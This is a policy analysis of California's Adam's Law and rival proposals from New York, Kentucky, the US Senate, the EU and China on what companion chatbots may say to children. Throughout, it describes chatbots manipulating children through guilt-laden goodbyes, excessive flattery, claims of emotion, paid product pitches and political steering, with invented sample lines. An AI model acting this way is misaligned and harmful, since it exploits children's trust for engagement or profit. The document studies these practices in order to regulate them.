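Campaigners objected to the initiative's content and to how its sponsors had proposed it. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The sponsors halted the initiative, and legislators built on its framework in SB 1119.

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended it twice in August before passing it on August 31.

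### Which characters the law covers

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A chatbot can meet this definition even if the company does not market it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's briefing, that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly committee gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

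Adam's Law takes its definition from SB 243, including three exclusions that appear in LegiScan's *Bill Text*:

- Bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance.
- Video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health.
- Stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response.

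The exclusion for video games allows some commercial steering, because a character that talks only about the game can still urge a child to buy better armor. The exclusion for voice assistants probably does not cover a plush toy made for children to love. SB 867 will keep many new toys like this off the market, but Adam's Law probably also applies to those that families already own, since it covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California.

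A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children (anyone under 18). A company that excludes children only has to check ages and publicly explain how it does so. Apps will check age largely by receiving a signal from the phone's operating system. On the web, companies will have to meet standards that the state's attorney general is still writing. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed standards allow facial analysis and government identification, but not just asking users how old they are.

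The age signal could fail for a toy that, like My Friend Cayla, works through an app on a parent's phone. The signal might reflect the parent's age, and the company might then treat a four-year-old as an adult.

SB 243's rules for minors end when Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but their replacements do not start until July 1. For the six months in between, California will apparently not require chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

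### Settings that only a parent can change

The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for children:

- No persistent memory.
- No push notifications.
- No more than one hour in a single continuous session.
- No more than two hours a day with all of a company's companion chatbots combined.

Parents can change each setting and block access completely for a child under 16. If the child's account is not linked to a parent's, the settings must stay as they are.

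Turning off memory removes much of what makes a chatbot more personal than a cartoon host. With memory off, a character could not bring up a child's swimming lesson or return to a fear the child confided last week. The law still lets a company keep information that it needs to protect the child's safety, identify the user or apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. A reading level would presumably count as a preference, and a note that the child loves foxes might too. A company could build a fairly detailed picture of the child from such notes.

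The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. A company may store their conversations for them to continue later, as long as it doesn't use these to build a lasting profile. The law also seems to allow full memory by default for this age group if the company has effective safeguards, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to topics the company has identified as risky. These safeguards are meant to keep memory from weakening the chatbot's other safety measures, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a character from using what a 16-year-old has confided to make a suggestion more persuasive.

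The rule on notifications became stricter as the bill progressed. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyzed a version that would have blocked them only between midnight and 6 a.m., and during school hours on weekdays. The final version turns them off all day, which would have prevented the weekend invitation that a Character.AI superhero sent to "Amir", the 14-year-old in ParentsTogether Action's test. It might not have prevented the emails that "Olivia" received, because an email is not normally called a push notification. It also would not clearly stop a toy from speaking up in a child's bedroom after ten minutes of silence.

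The time limits restrict engagement steering without anyone having to judge what the character said. The conversation has to stop, however persuasive the character's cliffhangers are. But the law sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child could perhaps start a second hour a minute after finishing the first. She could also switch to another company's chatbot after using up her two hours.

### What a character may not say

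Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct toward children. Some concern dangers such as self-harm, sexual material and medical advice. Others restrict the ways in which a character can use a child's affection:

| Conduct that operators must try to prevent | An invented example | A remark that is probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently | "You should come and see me every day." | "Good night. Sleep well." |
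| Asking for spending framed as necessary to keep the relationship | "Without Premium, we can't be friends anymore." | "That story is part of Premium." |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | "I know you better than anyone does." | "You told me you like foxes." |
| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | "When you're sad, come to me first." | "Is there a grown-up you could tell?" |
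| Excessive praise or flattery | "You're the cleverest girl in the world!" | "Yes, five shells is right." |

The law also covers claims that a chatbot is human, conscious or capable of emotion. This clause may do more to prevent clingy goodbyes than the one on breaks, because "I'll feel very sad if you go" is a claim to have emotions, whatever effect it has on the child. The warm chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study told a student "I care", which might also break the rule.

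A strict reading of the clause, though, would also cover storybook characters. A fox that says he was scared of the thunder is claiming an emotion. The law has no exception for pretend play, although a court might distinguish a line in a story from a character's plea to a child at bedtime.

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the most effective reply to a goodbye was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The law might not cover this. The hint could count as discouraging a break if a child has said good night, but it doesn't mention breaks, emotions or coming back. A company that wants to be safe can have its characters accept the first goodbye, as the well-being app Flourish did.

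The spending clause is also narrow. It applies when a character makes its friendship conditional on a purchase. If the character cheerfully recommends the same purchase without that condition, the advertising rule applies instead.

The clause on praise began as a ban on responses that were "excessively sycophantic". The June version defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement, and required a likely and substantial effect on the user's autonomy. Industry groups called this subjective. Under the final version, the only test is whether the praise is disproportionate to the context, which an inspector can judge from a transcript without knowing why the model gave it. But this test covers less, because a character that agrees with everything a child says without ever praising her would no longer break the rule.

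"Reasonable measures" also means that a prosecutor would have to show that a company had not done enough to prevent a character from saying one of these things, not just that a character said it. The law sets no acceptable rate for such statements. It would be easier to enforce if companies tested a few thousand scripted goodbyes before each release and kept the results.

### The advertising rule

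Adam's Law bans two kinds of targeted advertising to children. A company may not show them ads based on their activity across other companies' sites and services. It also may not target ads at a child using "personal information about the child in a conversational chat". This wording could refer either to information that the child reveals in a chat, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* describes it, or to ads that appear in a chat, wherever the information came from.

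The law allows "age-appropriate contextual advertising". A company may choose these ads using the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services that she expresses during the session, but it may not use this information to build a profile of her. The company must clearly and conspicuously label any advertising it displays to a child.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from "facilitating" ads that break these rules during a conversation. This duty does not apply to product recommendations that the user explicitly requests. A child can ask which bucket is best and get an answer, a situation that didn't arise under the broadcast rules. The exemption also covers paid recommendations, but it applies only to the duty to control what the chatbot says. The separate requirement to label advertising should still apply if a company has been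 paid for the answer.

Earlier versions of the bill restricted selling much more tightly:

| Version | Ads during a conversation | Product placement | Targeted ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot measure, January 2026 | No general ban | No specific rule | Banned if based on activity on other companies' services |
| March draft | Operators must prevent product ads | Banned | Banned |
| April and June drafts | Operators must prevent product ads | Banned if it uses the child's data | Banned if they use the child's data |
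| Final law | Allowed if they follow the labeling and targeting rules | No specific rule | Banned if based on activity on other companies' services or on personal information in a chat, with exceptions for contextual ads |

The April amendment added only the words "using data about the child", and the Senate Judiciary Committee described it as a clarification. The amendment narrowed the ban on targeting, but a separate clause still required operators to prevent product ads during chats. In August, the Assembly rewrote that clause to cover only ads that break the targeting and labeling rules. A character may now recommend a sponsor's product to any child if the recommendation follows those rules.

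The Senate committee had given a good reason for the stricter version. It argued that ads in a chat are "more likely to feel like recommendations from a friend", and compared them to a restaurant suggestion that you learn your best friend was paid to make. Even if a label tells the child about the payment, she still hears the ad as a friend's recommendation.

### Four things Pip might say

Suppose that Pip, the plush fox of the earlier examples, becomes a character in a phone app, because SB 867 bars the sale of new plush versions until 2031. Adam's Law and the broadcast ban on host-selling would treat his remarks quite differently:

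| What Pip does | Adam's Law | The host-selling rule, if Pip did it on his television show |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks a labeled ad for a bucket | Probably allowed | Prohibited |
| Promotes his own new film | Needs a label if it counts as advertising | Prohibited in a commercial, allowed in the story |
| Volunteers a political opinion that nobody paid for | Allowed | Not covered |
| Suggests a library book unprompted | Probably allowed | Not covered |

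A seven-year-old tells Pip, an AI toy without a screen, that she needs a new bucket for the beach. Pip replies, "This is an ad. The Sandy Bay bucket has a handle that's easy to carry." The child has expressed an interest in a product, so the company may use that interest to choose the ad. The only doubt about the label is whether a spoken ad counts as "displayed". A court would probably decide that it does, since otherwise ads on a toy without a screen would need no label.

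The host-selling rule would prohibit Pip's ad however clearly he announced it. Kunkel's experiment gives some support to the stricter approach. Most of the older children could identify the ad as a commercial when an interviewer asked, but host-selling still made them like the cereal more.

Adam's Law is stricter about how a character tailors its pitch. In the earlier example, a 14-year-old who is nervous about her first race asks an AI character what to wear. The character could deliver a labeled ad for running shoes, but if it told her that the shoe helps nervous beginners feel steady, it would be using her anxiety to sell to her. Her anxiety is personal information that goes beyond her interest in shoes, so that ad would probably be illegal even with a label.

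Pip mentions, unprompted, that his new film opens on Friday and has a very good chase in it. No sponsor has paid for the remark. Adam's Law doesn't define advertising, so a company could argue that Pip is only talking about his life. A prosecutor could answer that the remark promotes something the company sells. The FCC used similar reasoning in 2004, when it decided to count as commercial time many of the promotions that television stations ran for their own programs.

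Even if the prosecutor won, Pip would only need to add a label. On television, he could not repeat the pitch in a commercial during his show, although the writers could base a whole episode on the film's plot. An AI character has no such boundary between story and commercial, and its maker would probably be most tempted to have the character promote its own merchandise. The same uncertainty applies to the robot Miko's suggestion to open Disney Stories, which required a subscription.

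Suppose a child mentions a fishing boat, and Pip tells her that catching fish is cruel and that good families vote to stop it. Nothing in Adam's Law prohibits this political opinion, because Pip isn't selling anything, asking her to stay or encouraging her to hurt anyone. The default settings would stop Pip from drawing on earlier conversations about fish, but he could give the same opinion to every child who mentioned a boat. The host-selling rule wouldn't cover the remark either. If a campaign group had paid for it, it might count as advertising and need a label.

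A nine-year-old has seen an octopus at an aquarium, and Pip suggests looking for a book about octopuses at the library. Most parents would welcome this kind of educational steering. It is probably legal, because the book is free and nobody has paid for the suggestion, so it is not an advertisement in the ordinary sense.

A cautious lawyer might still worry that unrequested recommendations sometimes count as advertising, because the law exempts recommendations that a child explicitly requests. A company might then stop Pip from naming books unless a child asks, although he could still sell her a bucket with a label. Defining advertising as promotion that benefits the company or a sponsor would remove this problem and settle the question about Pip's film.

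### Penalties, lawsuits and audits

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Basing the maximum on the number of children affected helps with a problem from the FCC's *Team Hot Wheels* case, where commissioners disagreed about whether one technical error should count as many violations. If a negligent instruction made Pip deliver an unlabeled ad to 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million, though a court could impose far less.

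Families can sue over violations of the default settings and conduct rules, but only if the child suffers actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A family that bought a $30 beach set because of an illegal ad could not sue under this law, so in practice enforcement of the advertising rule will depend almost entirely on prosecutors.

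Independent audits could provide some of the evidence prosecutors will need. Existing chatbots need an initial audit by January 1, 2029, then another every two years. The auditor gets access to the company's relevant documents. The company must send the attorney general a summary of the audit and publish a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

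Until 2032, however, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit. That probably exempts most makers of AI toys and small companion apps, including some whose products discourage users from ending a conversation. Exempt companies still have to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination, so a company would have little reason to look for political steering.

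### Supporters and industry

Supporters include Common Sense Media, the Los Angeles school district and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. The initiative argued that children confide in chatbots and that companies could turn those confidences into advertising revenue, which it called "the ultimate commodification of intimacy". Its letter praised a bill that would "prohibit advertising", but the final law does not prohibit it.

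Some groups asked for stricter limits that did not make it into the law. A teachers' union wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to prohibit unpredictable rewards, much as the early draft of SB 243 would have. A ban on unpredictable rewards might not have covered Miko's daily gems, since a child knows she will get them if she comes back the next day.

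A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The coalition argued that the clause on discouraging breaks did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary conversation. It also argued that children vary too much to apply a standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to applying the same time limits to a companion app and to an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

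TechNet's objection is strong. A general-purpose assistant can fall under the law because it is capable of companionship, even if a student uses it only for chemistry. A parent can raise the two-hour limit, but a student whose parents never link an account remains subject to it. Limiting the cap to social conversation would be fairer in principle, but a company would then have to judge, minute by minute, whether a chat about chemistry had become social.

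The industry won several other concessions. The final law does not provide for punitive damages, and it requires audits every two years instead of every year. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that the August 28 amendments narrowed families' right to sue, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation that week. It is unclear whether he influenced any of the changes. OpenAI supported the final bill. In a letter to Newsom, its vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, called it a strong framework but said there would be chances to "improve key provisions" as the state put it into practice.

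### Free speech and privacy

The limits on advertising are the easiest part of the law to defend under the First Amendment, because commercial speech has weaker protection than most other speech. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that even the stricter version, which banned product ads during chats, was narrow enough to be constitutional. If so, legislators did not have to drop the ban to comply with the First Amendment.

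Limits on praise and emotional language are harder to defend. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to follow and invited censorship. The final wording is simpler, but a company still has to guess how much praise is disproportionate.

The Assembly committee's staff replied that the First Amendment protects people, and that restricting text no person chose may not violate anyone's rights. In a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a Florida judge rejected the company's free speech defense and let the case proceed. The parties then settled, leaving the broader free speech question open.

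The staff's argument could, awkwardly, make deliberate political steering of children harder to ban than accidental steering. If the company's founder wrote Pip's opinion about fishing into its instructions, Pip would be passing on a person's views, and the company would have a stronger claim to protection. The state would have a better case for restricting the opinion if it had emerged from training by accident.

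Age checks create a privacy problem for adults as well as children, because a company can't identify its younger users without checking everyone. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked legislators to protect all users, which would have made age checks unnecessary. Adam's Law lets a company skip the checks if it applies the children's default settings to every user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Most companies will probably check ages instead, because those settings would limit their adult customers to two hours a day.

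## Competing proposals for what an AI character may bring up

Adam's Law combines approaches that other proposals take separately. Some would keep children away from AI companions until the companies that make them prove they are safe. Others would restrict particular features, rely on parents and developers, or impose a general duty to act in the child's interest. Most of these proposals began as responses to suicide and sexual content, so they address steering unevenly. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker run by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists 13 state laws enacted by June 23, 2026. It classifies nine as protections against "extreme harms" and only a few as limits on manipulation.

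### Keeping children away until companions are proven safe

A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a company can release a companion chatbot to millions of teenagers without doing so. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, argues that the evidence no longer justifies this difference. She wants makers of new companions to show before launch that their products have working guardrails, do not foster excessive use and do not displace human relationships. She also wants an agency to have the power to recall companions already in use.

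Bernstein argues that a ban on AI companions for children amounts to a recall, because a company can redesign its product and bring it back. She points out that US regulators initially turn down more than a third of drug applications, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. A chatbot recall could also be quick, since a company can change its software remotely, as carmakers now do to fix some defects.

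Her best argument is that a company that makes its characters less manipulative may lose users to companies that don't, and a rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. The experiments on chatbot farewells partly support her, because a company whose characters stopped hinting at "one more thing" would probably lose some usage.

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, offers states a similar bill. Its *Model Legislation* defines companions partly by their "unprompted or unsolicited engagement with a user".

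It is hard to decide when a recalled product may return. Researchers can measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but they have no agreed test of whether a chatbot displaces friendships, and a convincing trial might take years. If no product can pass, the recall is effectively a ban. Bernstein would answer that delay also carries risk, because all users serve as test subjects until somebody acts. That is a good reason to remove pleading and guilt, which children don't need, but a weaker reason to remove a tutor.

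Her three tests also leave out most kinds of steering. A companion could have excellent guardrails and encourage children to see their friends, but still recommend the Pip Beach Set.

### Lost benefits and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that bans would cut young people off from support that is available at any hour, including on subjects they are afraid to raise at home, such as sexual orientation. It cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice, which shows that there is demand for the advice but not that the advice helps.

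The argument about age checks is stronger, because adults would also have to prove their age, and some have no government identification or want to stay anonymous. ITIF proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and the device would then signal this to apps and websites. Parents could also control time limits, rewards and flattering language.

Bernstein replies that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. ITIF makes the same complaint about bans. Both are probably right, but a child who evades a ban may reach a product designed for adults, while one who evades a time limit may still be using a version designed for children.

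ITIF's position on advertising is harder to defend. ITIF opposes banning targeted ads because they fund free services, which matter most to poorer families, and would instead require labels on paid content. Yet the same report dismisses warning labels, partly because children don't always understand them. A child who ignores a notice that her chatbot isn't human is unlikely to get much more from a "sponsored" label. Parents and inspectors could at least see from the label that someone had paid for the content.

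### The Senate bill on unprompted messages and advertising

The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (S. 4199), which U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced in March 2026, deals most directly with what an AI character may bring up. Its findings list "unprompted AI chatbot responses" among the manipulative features that keep users engaged. They also include the risk that companies may put ads in a chatbot's replies, or that training may subtly steer users toward certain products.

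The bill would ban advertising to anyone the company knows is under 18. It would also ban recommendations materially affected by a financial connection with the seller. Unlike Adam's Law, it makes no exception for labeled ads or for children who ask for a recommendation. Pip could still answer "which bucket is best?", but could not choose a bucket because its seller is a sponsor.

The ban applies to companies that "configure or modify" a chatbot to advertise. A preference for *The Little Mermaid* that a model picked up from ordinary text would probably be legal, because nobody configured it. Training a model to favor a sponsor should count as configuring it.

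To limit engagement steering, the bill requires the FTC to write rules against notifications, rewards for frequent use and typing bubbles. The rules must also prohibit a chatbot from producing output without the user's input "or any form of solicitation of engagement from a user".

That last phrase could mean two things. It may prohibit a chatbot from speaking unless the user has typed something or otherwise invited a reply. A tutor could then respond to a child's answer with another question, but could not offer a hint after ten seconds of silence. Or it may separately prohibit speaking first and soliciting engagement from the user. Elinor's science questions would then be illegal, because their purpose is to get the child to respond. The first reading is more sensible, and the FTC could adopt it in its rules, but legislators could remove the doubt by exempting questions that serve a lesson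 the child has started.

The bill doesn't require age checks. A company would be responsible if the circumstances made it reasonably clear that a user was a minor. This avoids much of ITIF's privacy objection, although it would protect fewer of the children whose age is hard to guess. Parents and state attorneys general could sue.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York went further than California in restricting how a chatbot may present itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The text of the law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars companies from offering 12 kinds of feature to users under 18. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

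An AI tutor would fall under this law, which covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law exempts systems for research and technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring and homework tools in schools and libraries. The final law keeps almost the same definition.

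The tutor could still ask how many shells are left after a wave takes two, because the law restricts only "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and similar comments about the child's feelings. Asking "You seem upset about fractions. What's wrong?" would probably break the rule if the child hadn't mentioned being upset, though a good teacher might well ask it. The tutor also couldn't claim to be the child's teacher, because the law bars chatbots from implying a professional relationship or an authority role.

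Limits on memory are another problem for AI tutors. A chatbot is not allowed to use information about "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. If a child's trouble with fractions counts as a personal matter, the tutor has to identify it again every day.

The list of features does not mention advertising, but it would block some of the most natural ways for a character to sell products. Chatbots may not offer "personal opinions", so Pip could not say that he loves his beach set, though he could still say that it costs $30 and comes with a bucket.

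The same clause applies to political steering, which most of the other proposals do not address. Pip could not say, "I think catching fish is cruel," but he might be able to say, "Catching fish is cruel," because that is not framed as his opinion. The clause would then prohibit the safer statement, since a child is more likely to question a view presented as an opinion. It might also not cover the toy Miiloo's statement that Taiwan's status is an established fact.

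Pip himself might not be allowed under the bill, because a chatbot may not suggest that it is a character who is alive or has human emotions. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), was stricter and would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me".

### Definitions that depend on unprompted questions

New York already had a law on AI companions, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). It covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Operators of these systems must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

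A math tutor would normally fall outside this definition, but so might a friendly character that remembers everything and never asks how the child feels, even if children confide in it. A company could arguably avoid the duty to look for suicidal thoughts by turning off such questions. It seems better to restrict unprompted questions directly where they cause harm than to make safety duties depend on whether a character asks them.

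The Kentucky General Assembly's HB 227, *An Act relating to addictive online platforms* (2026), used a broader phrase. As introduced in January 2026, it defined companions partly by "unprompted or unsolicited questions, topics, ideas, or advice" that go beyond a factual response, which covers nearly everything a good tutor does. The definition also mentions a distinct persona, personalized interactions and conversation about personal matters. Calvert's Dora, who asked children about their favorite balloon color as well as about arithmetic, would probably fit this definition if she ran on generative AI.

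HB 227 would not have banned the character. The company would have needed a parent's verified consent for children under 13 and could not have shown them ads based on their personal information. The bill applied only to companion services with more than ten million registered users, so it would not have covered most toymakers.

Public Citizen's *Model State Law* avoids the problem of the tutor by distinguishing questions by their purpose. It would prohibit chatbots from simulating feelings or a personal relationship with a minor, and from "companionship nudging", which it defines as "reminding, prompting, or nudging the user to return for emotional support or companionship". A tutor could still ask about shells and suggest another lesson tomorrow, but Pip could not say that he would be lonely without the child. He could, however, leave her wondering what was inside the cave, and the model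 law does not address products or politics.

An inspector can check a transcript against lists like these without proving harm or knowing why the model said something. However, companies can switch to tactics that aren't listed. New York partly addresses this by letting its attorney general add features that simulate companionship to its list.

ITIF objects that some items are also too vague, because one user may see flattery where another sees politeness. It adds that people prefer flattering models even when those models give bad advice. For children, that preference seems a stronger reason to limit flattery than to allow it.

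Public Citizen also warns legislators against cutting children off abruptly, because sudden changes to chatbots have triggered mental health crises in users who depended on them. It recommends letting existing users reduce their use gradually while admitting no new ones, a precaution that bans and recalls would also need.

### Developers' rules and advertising codes

Developers can act faster than legislators and know things outsiders can't, including how they trained a model. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, and treat them neither as young children nor as adults. The Model Spec also prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own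 agenda.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out hidden agendas. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is engaging. Claude should also adjust its behavior when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, even though Anthropic's own app is for adults. Meta restricts access instead. Teenagers may use its AI characters only if a parent approves, according to ITIF.

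These rules suit a general-purpose assistant better than they suit Pip. A ban on a model pursuing its own agenda doesn't clearly cover a toymaker's agenda, which the model receives as an instruction to mention the beach set. OpenAI's principles also apply only from age 13, while the toys that use its models are for much younger children.

Companies also enforce their own rules. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear only after campaigners had published their tests. Defenders of self-regulation can reply that testers can check a product against a published rule, and that a company that breaks a public promise risks an FTC case for deception, but neither helps much if the company changes the promise first.

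The advertising industry has the most relevant code on characters. In its guidelines, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), the industry body that questioned Cayla's maker, has long told advertisers not to use a program's characters in ads during or next to that program. In May 2024 CARU warned that the guidelines also apply to AI, and told advertisers not to use AI to mislead children into thinking they have a personal relationship with a brand's character.

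That warning comes closer than any of the American statutes discussed here to addressing the central problem, a character that sells to children by befriending them. But CARU relies on companies to cooperate, and Cayla's maker did not.

### A duty of loyalty to the child

A duty of loyalty would require a company to put the child's interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must for a client. According to Bernstein, North Carolina's SB 624 would prohibit platforms from fostering emotional dependence but does not list particular features. Virginia's SB 796 would stop companies from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being. Public Citizen reports that the Virginia Senate passed the bill but that legislators carried it over to 2027.

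This approach handles tactics that nobody thought to list well. A cliffhanger at bedtime serves the company and makes the child lose sleep, whether or not the character mentions feelings. The question about the shells serves the child, but a tutor that asks 40 more questions because longer sessions sell subscriptions does not, even if each question is a good one.

ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* objects that the duty of loyalty is vague and courts have not defined it, so companies may protect themselves by restricting useful conversations. This is a serious problem for small companies that can't afford to litigate what loyalty means. Regulators could reduce it by publishing examples of loyal behavior, such as a character letting a child leave after the first goodbye. They could also treat a paid recommendation to a child as disloyal unless the company proves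 otherwise.

A duty of loyalty to the child works less well for politics. The company that makes Pip may gain nothing from the character's views on fishing and may sincerely believe that they make children kinder. Parents who fish will disagree, and loyalty to the child doesn't settle who is right. A duty that also required companies to respect parents' choices would help with a six-year-old, but a 16-year-old has some claim to hear views that her parents reject.

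### UNICEF, the European Union and China

UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, asks governments and companies to support children's best interests, development and well-being. It is not legally binding, but it draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which also gives children a right to information and to express their views. A rule that stopped AI characters from asking any unprompted questions could therefore conflict with the guidance as easily as one that let them make any sales pitch.

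Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and materially distort their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by encouraging increasingly risky challenges. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm, so it can cover behavior that a model learned in training. But it probably doesn't cover harms as small as an unwanted $30 beach set or ten minutes of lost sleep, because the harm must be significant.

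China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required a special mode for minors and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companionship service. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. The rule against obstruction would cover Miko's protests when a user says goodbye more directly than most American proposals do.

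The Chinese approach also controls political content, but by requiring AI services to follow the state's values. It would restrain a toymaker with unusual opinions but would not prevent Miiloo's answer on Taiwan, which matches the government's position. The main danger of asking any government to decide which political remarks a character may make to children is that it could allow the ones that promote its own views.

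### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Selling | Keeping the child talking | Politics and morals | Teaching | Who decides | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or recall until proven safe | Stops it in banned products | Must not foster excessive use | Stops it in banned products | May block tutors that act as companions | State | Safety tests, reports of harm |
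| ITIF's parental controls and labels | Allowed with a label | Parents set limits | No specific rule | Allowed | Mostly parents | Parents' checks, missing labels |
| S. 4199 | Banned | Bans notifications, rewards and speaking first | No specific rule | Depends on how the FTC reads "solicitation" | State, with the child choosing when to talk | Message logs, settings, contracts |
| New York's 2026 law | No specific rule, but no personal opinions | Bans emotional appeals | Bans remarks framed as the chatbot's opinions | Allowed, with limits on memory and emotional questions | State | Transcripts, test conversations |
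| Kentucky's HB 227, as introduced | No ads based on personal information | Bans listed "addictive" features for children | No specific rule | Allowed with consent | Parents, within state limits | Account records, complaints |
| Public Citizen's model law | No specific rule | Bans simulated feelings and companionship nudges | No specific rule | Allowed | State | Transcripts, test conversations |
| Developers' rules and CARU's code | Limits on characters in ads | Varies by company | Some ban hidden agendas | Allowed | Developers and advertisers | Internal monitoring, outside tests |
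| Duty of loyalty | Disloyal if it puts profit first | Disloyal if it harms the child | Unclear | Allowed if it serves the child | Courts | Company records, lawsuits |
| EU ban on exploiting age | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Allowed | State | Investigations, evidence of harm |
| China's 2025 draft | No rule specific to characters | Bans obstructing exit, requires pauses | State controls content | Allowed within content rules | State and guardians | Official assessments |

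Children decide very little under any of these proposals. S. 4199 gives them the most initiative, because the chatbot must wait for them to begin. A character could give an older child more say by asking, "Do you want me to suggest things, or just answer?" That would do little for a four-year-old, who can't judge what she is agreeing to.

Proposals that would be easier to enforce tend to cover less. A tester can find a notification in minutes, but showing that a company trained a character to favor its own products might require the training records. Public Citizen reports that Tennessee has made it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. To enforce that law, an investigator would have to connect what the chatbot said to how its developer trained it.

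### Free speech and the courts

American courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI said only that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, which the parties later settled. Bernstein cites the lawsuit when writing that courts have declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, but the ruling was narrower than that.

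Bernstein also argues that features such as flattery and simulated humanity are part of a product's design, so legislators can regulate them as they would a faulty part. She points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through the design of their services. Her argument works well for notifications and daily rewards but is less convincing for flattery, because a chatbot flatters with words, and an inspector has to read them to find the violation.

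Recent rulings on social media laws point in different directions:

- In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, finding that the challenge would probably succeed under the First Amendment, according to Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*.
- In June, a judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age verification and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).
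- The same month, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick, in Techdirt's *Netchoice stories*, criticizes the court for relying on a moral panic.
- In August, a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that he considered personalized feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech.

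The Virginia ruling suggests that chatbot laws with time limits could be vulnerable in court, including Adam's Law, which sets a default limit of two hours a day. The Nebraska ruling suggests that tools for parents are legally safer than age checks, although the Ohio decision shows that courts disagree.

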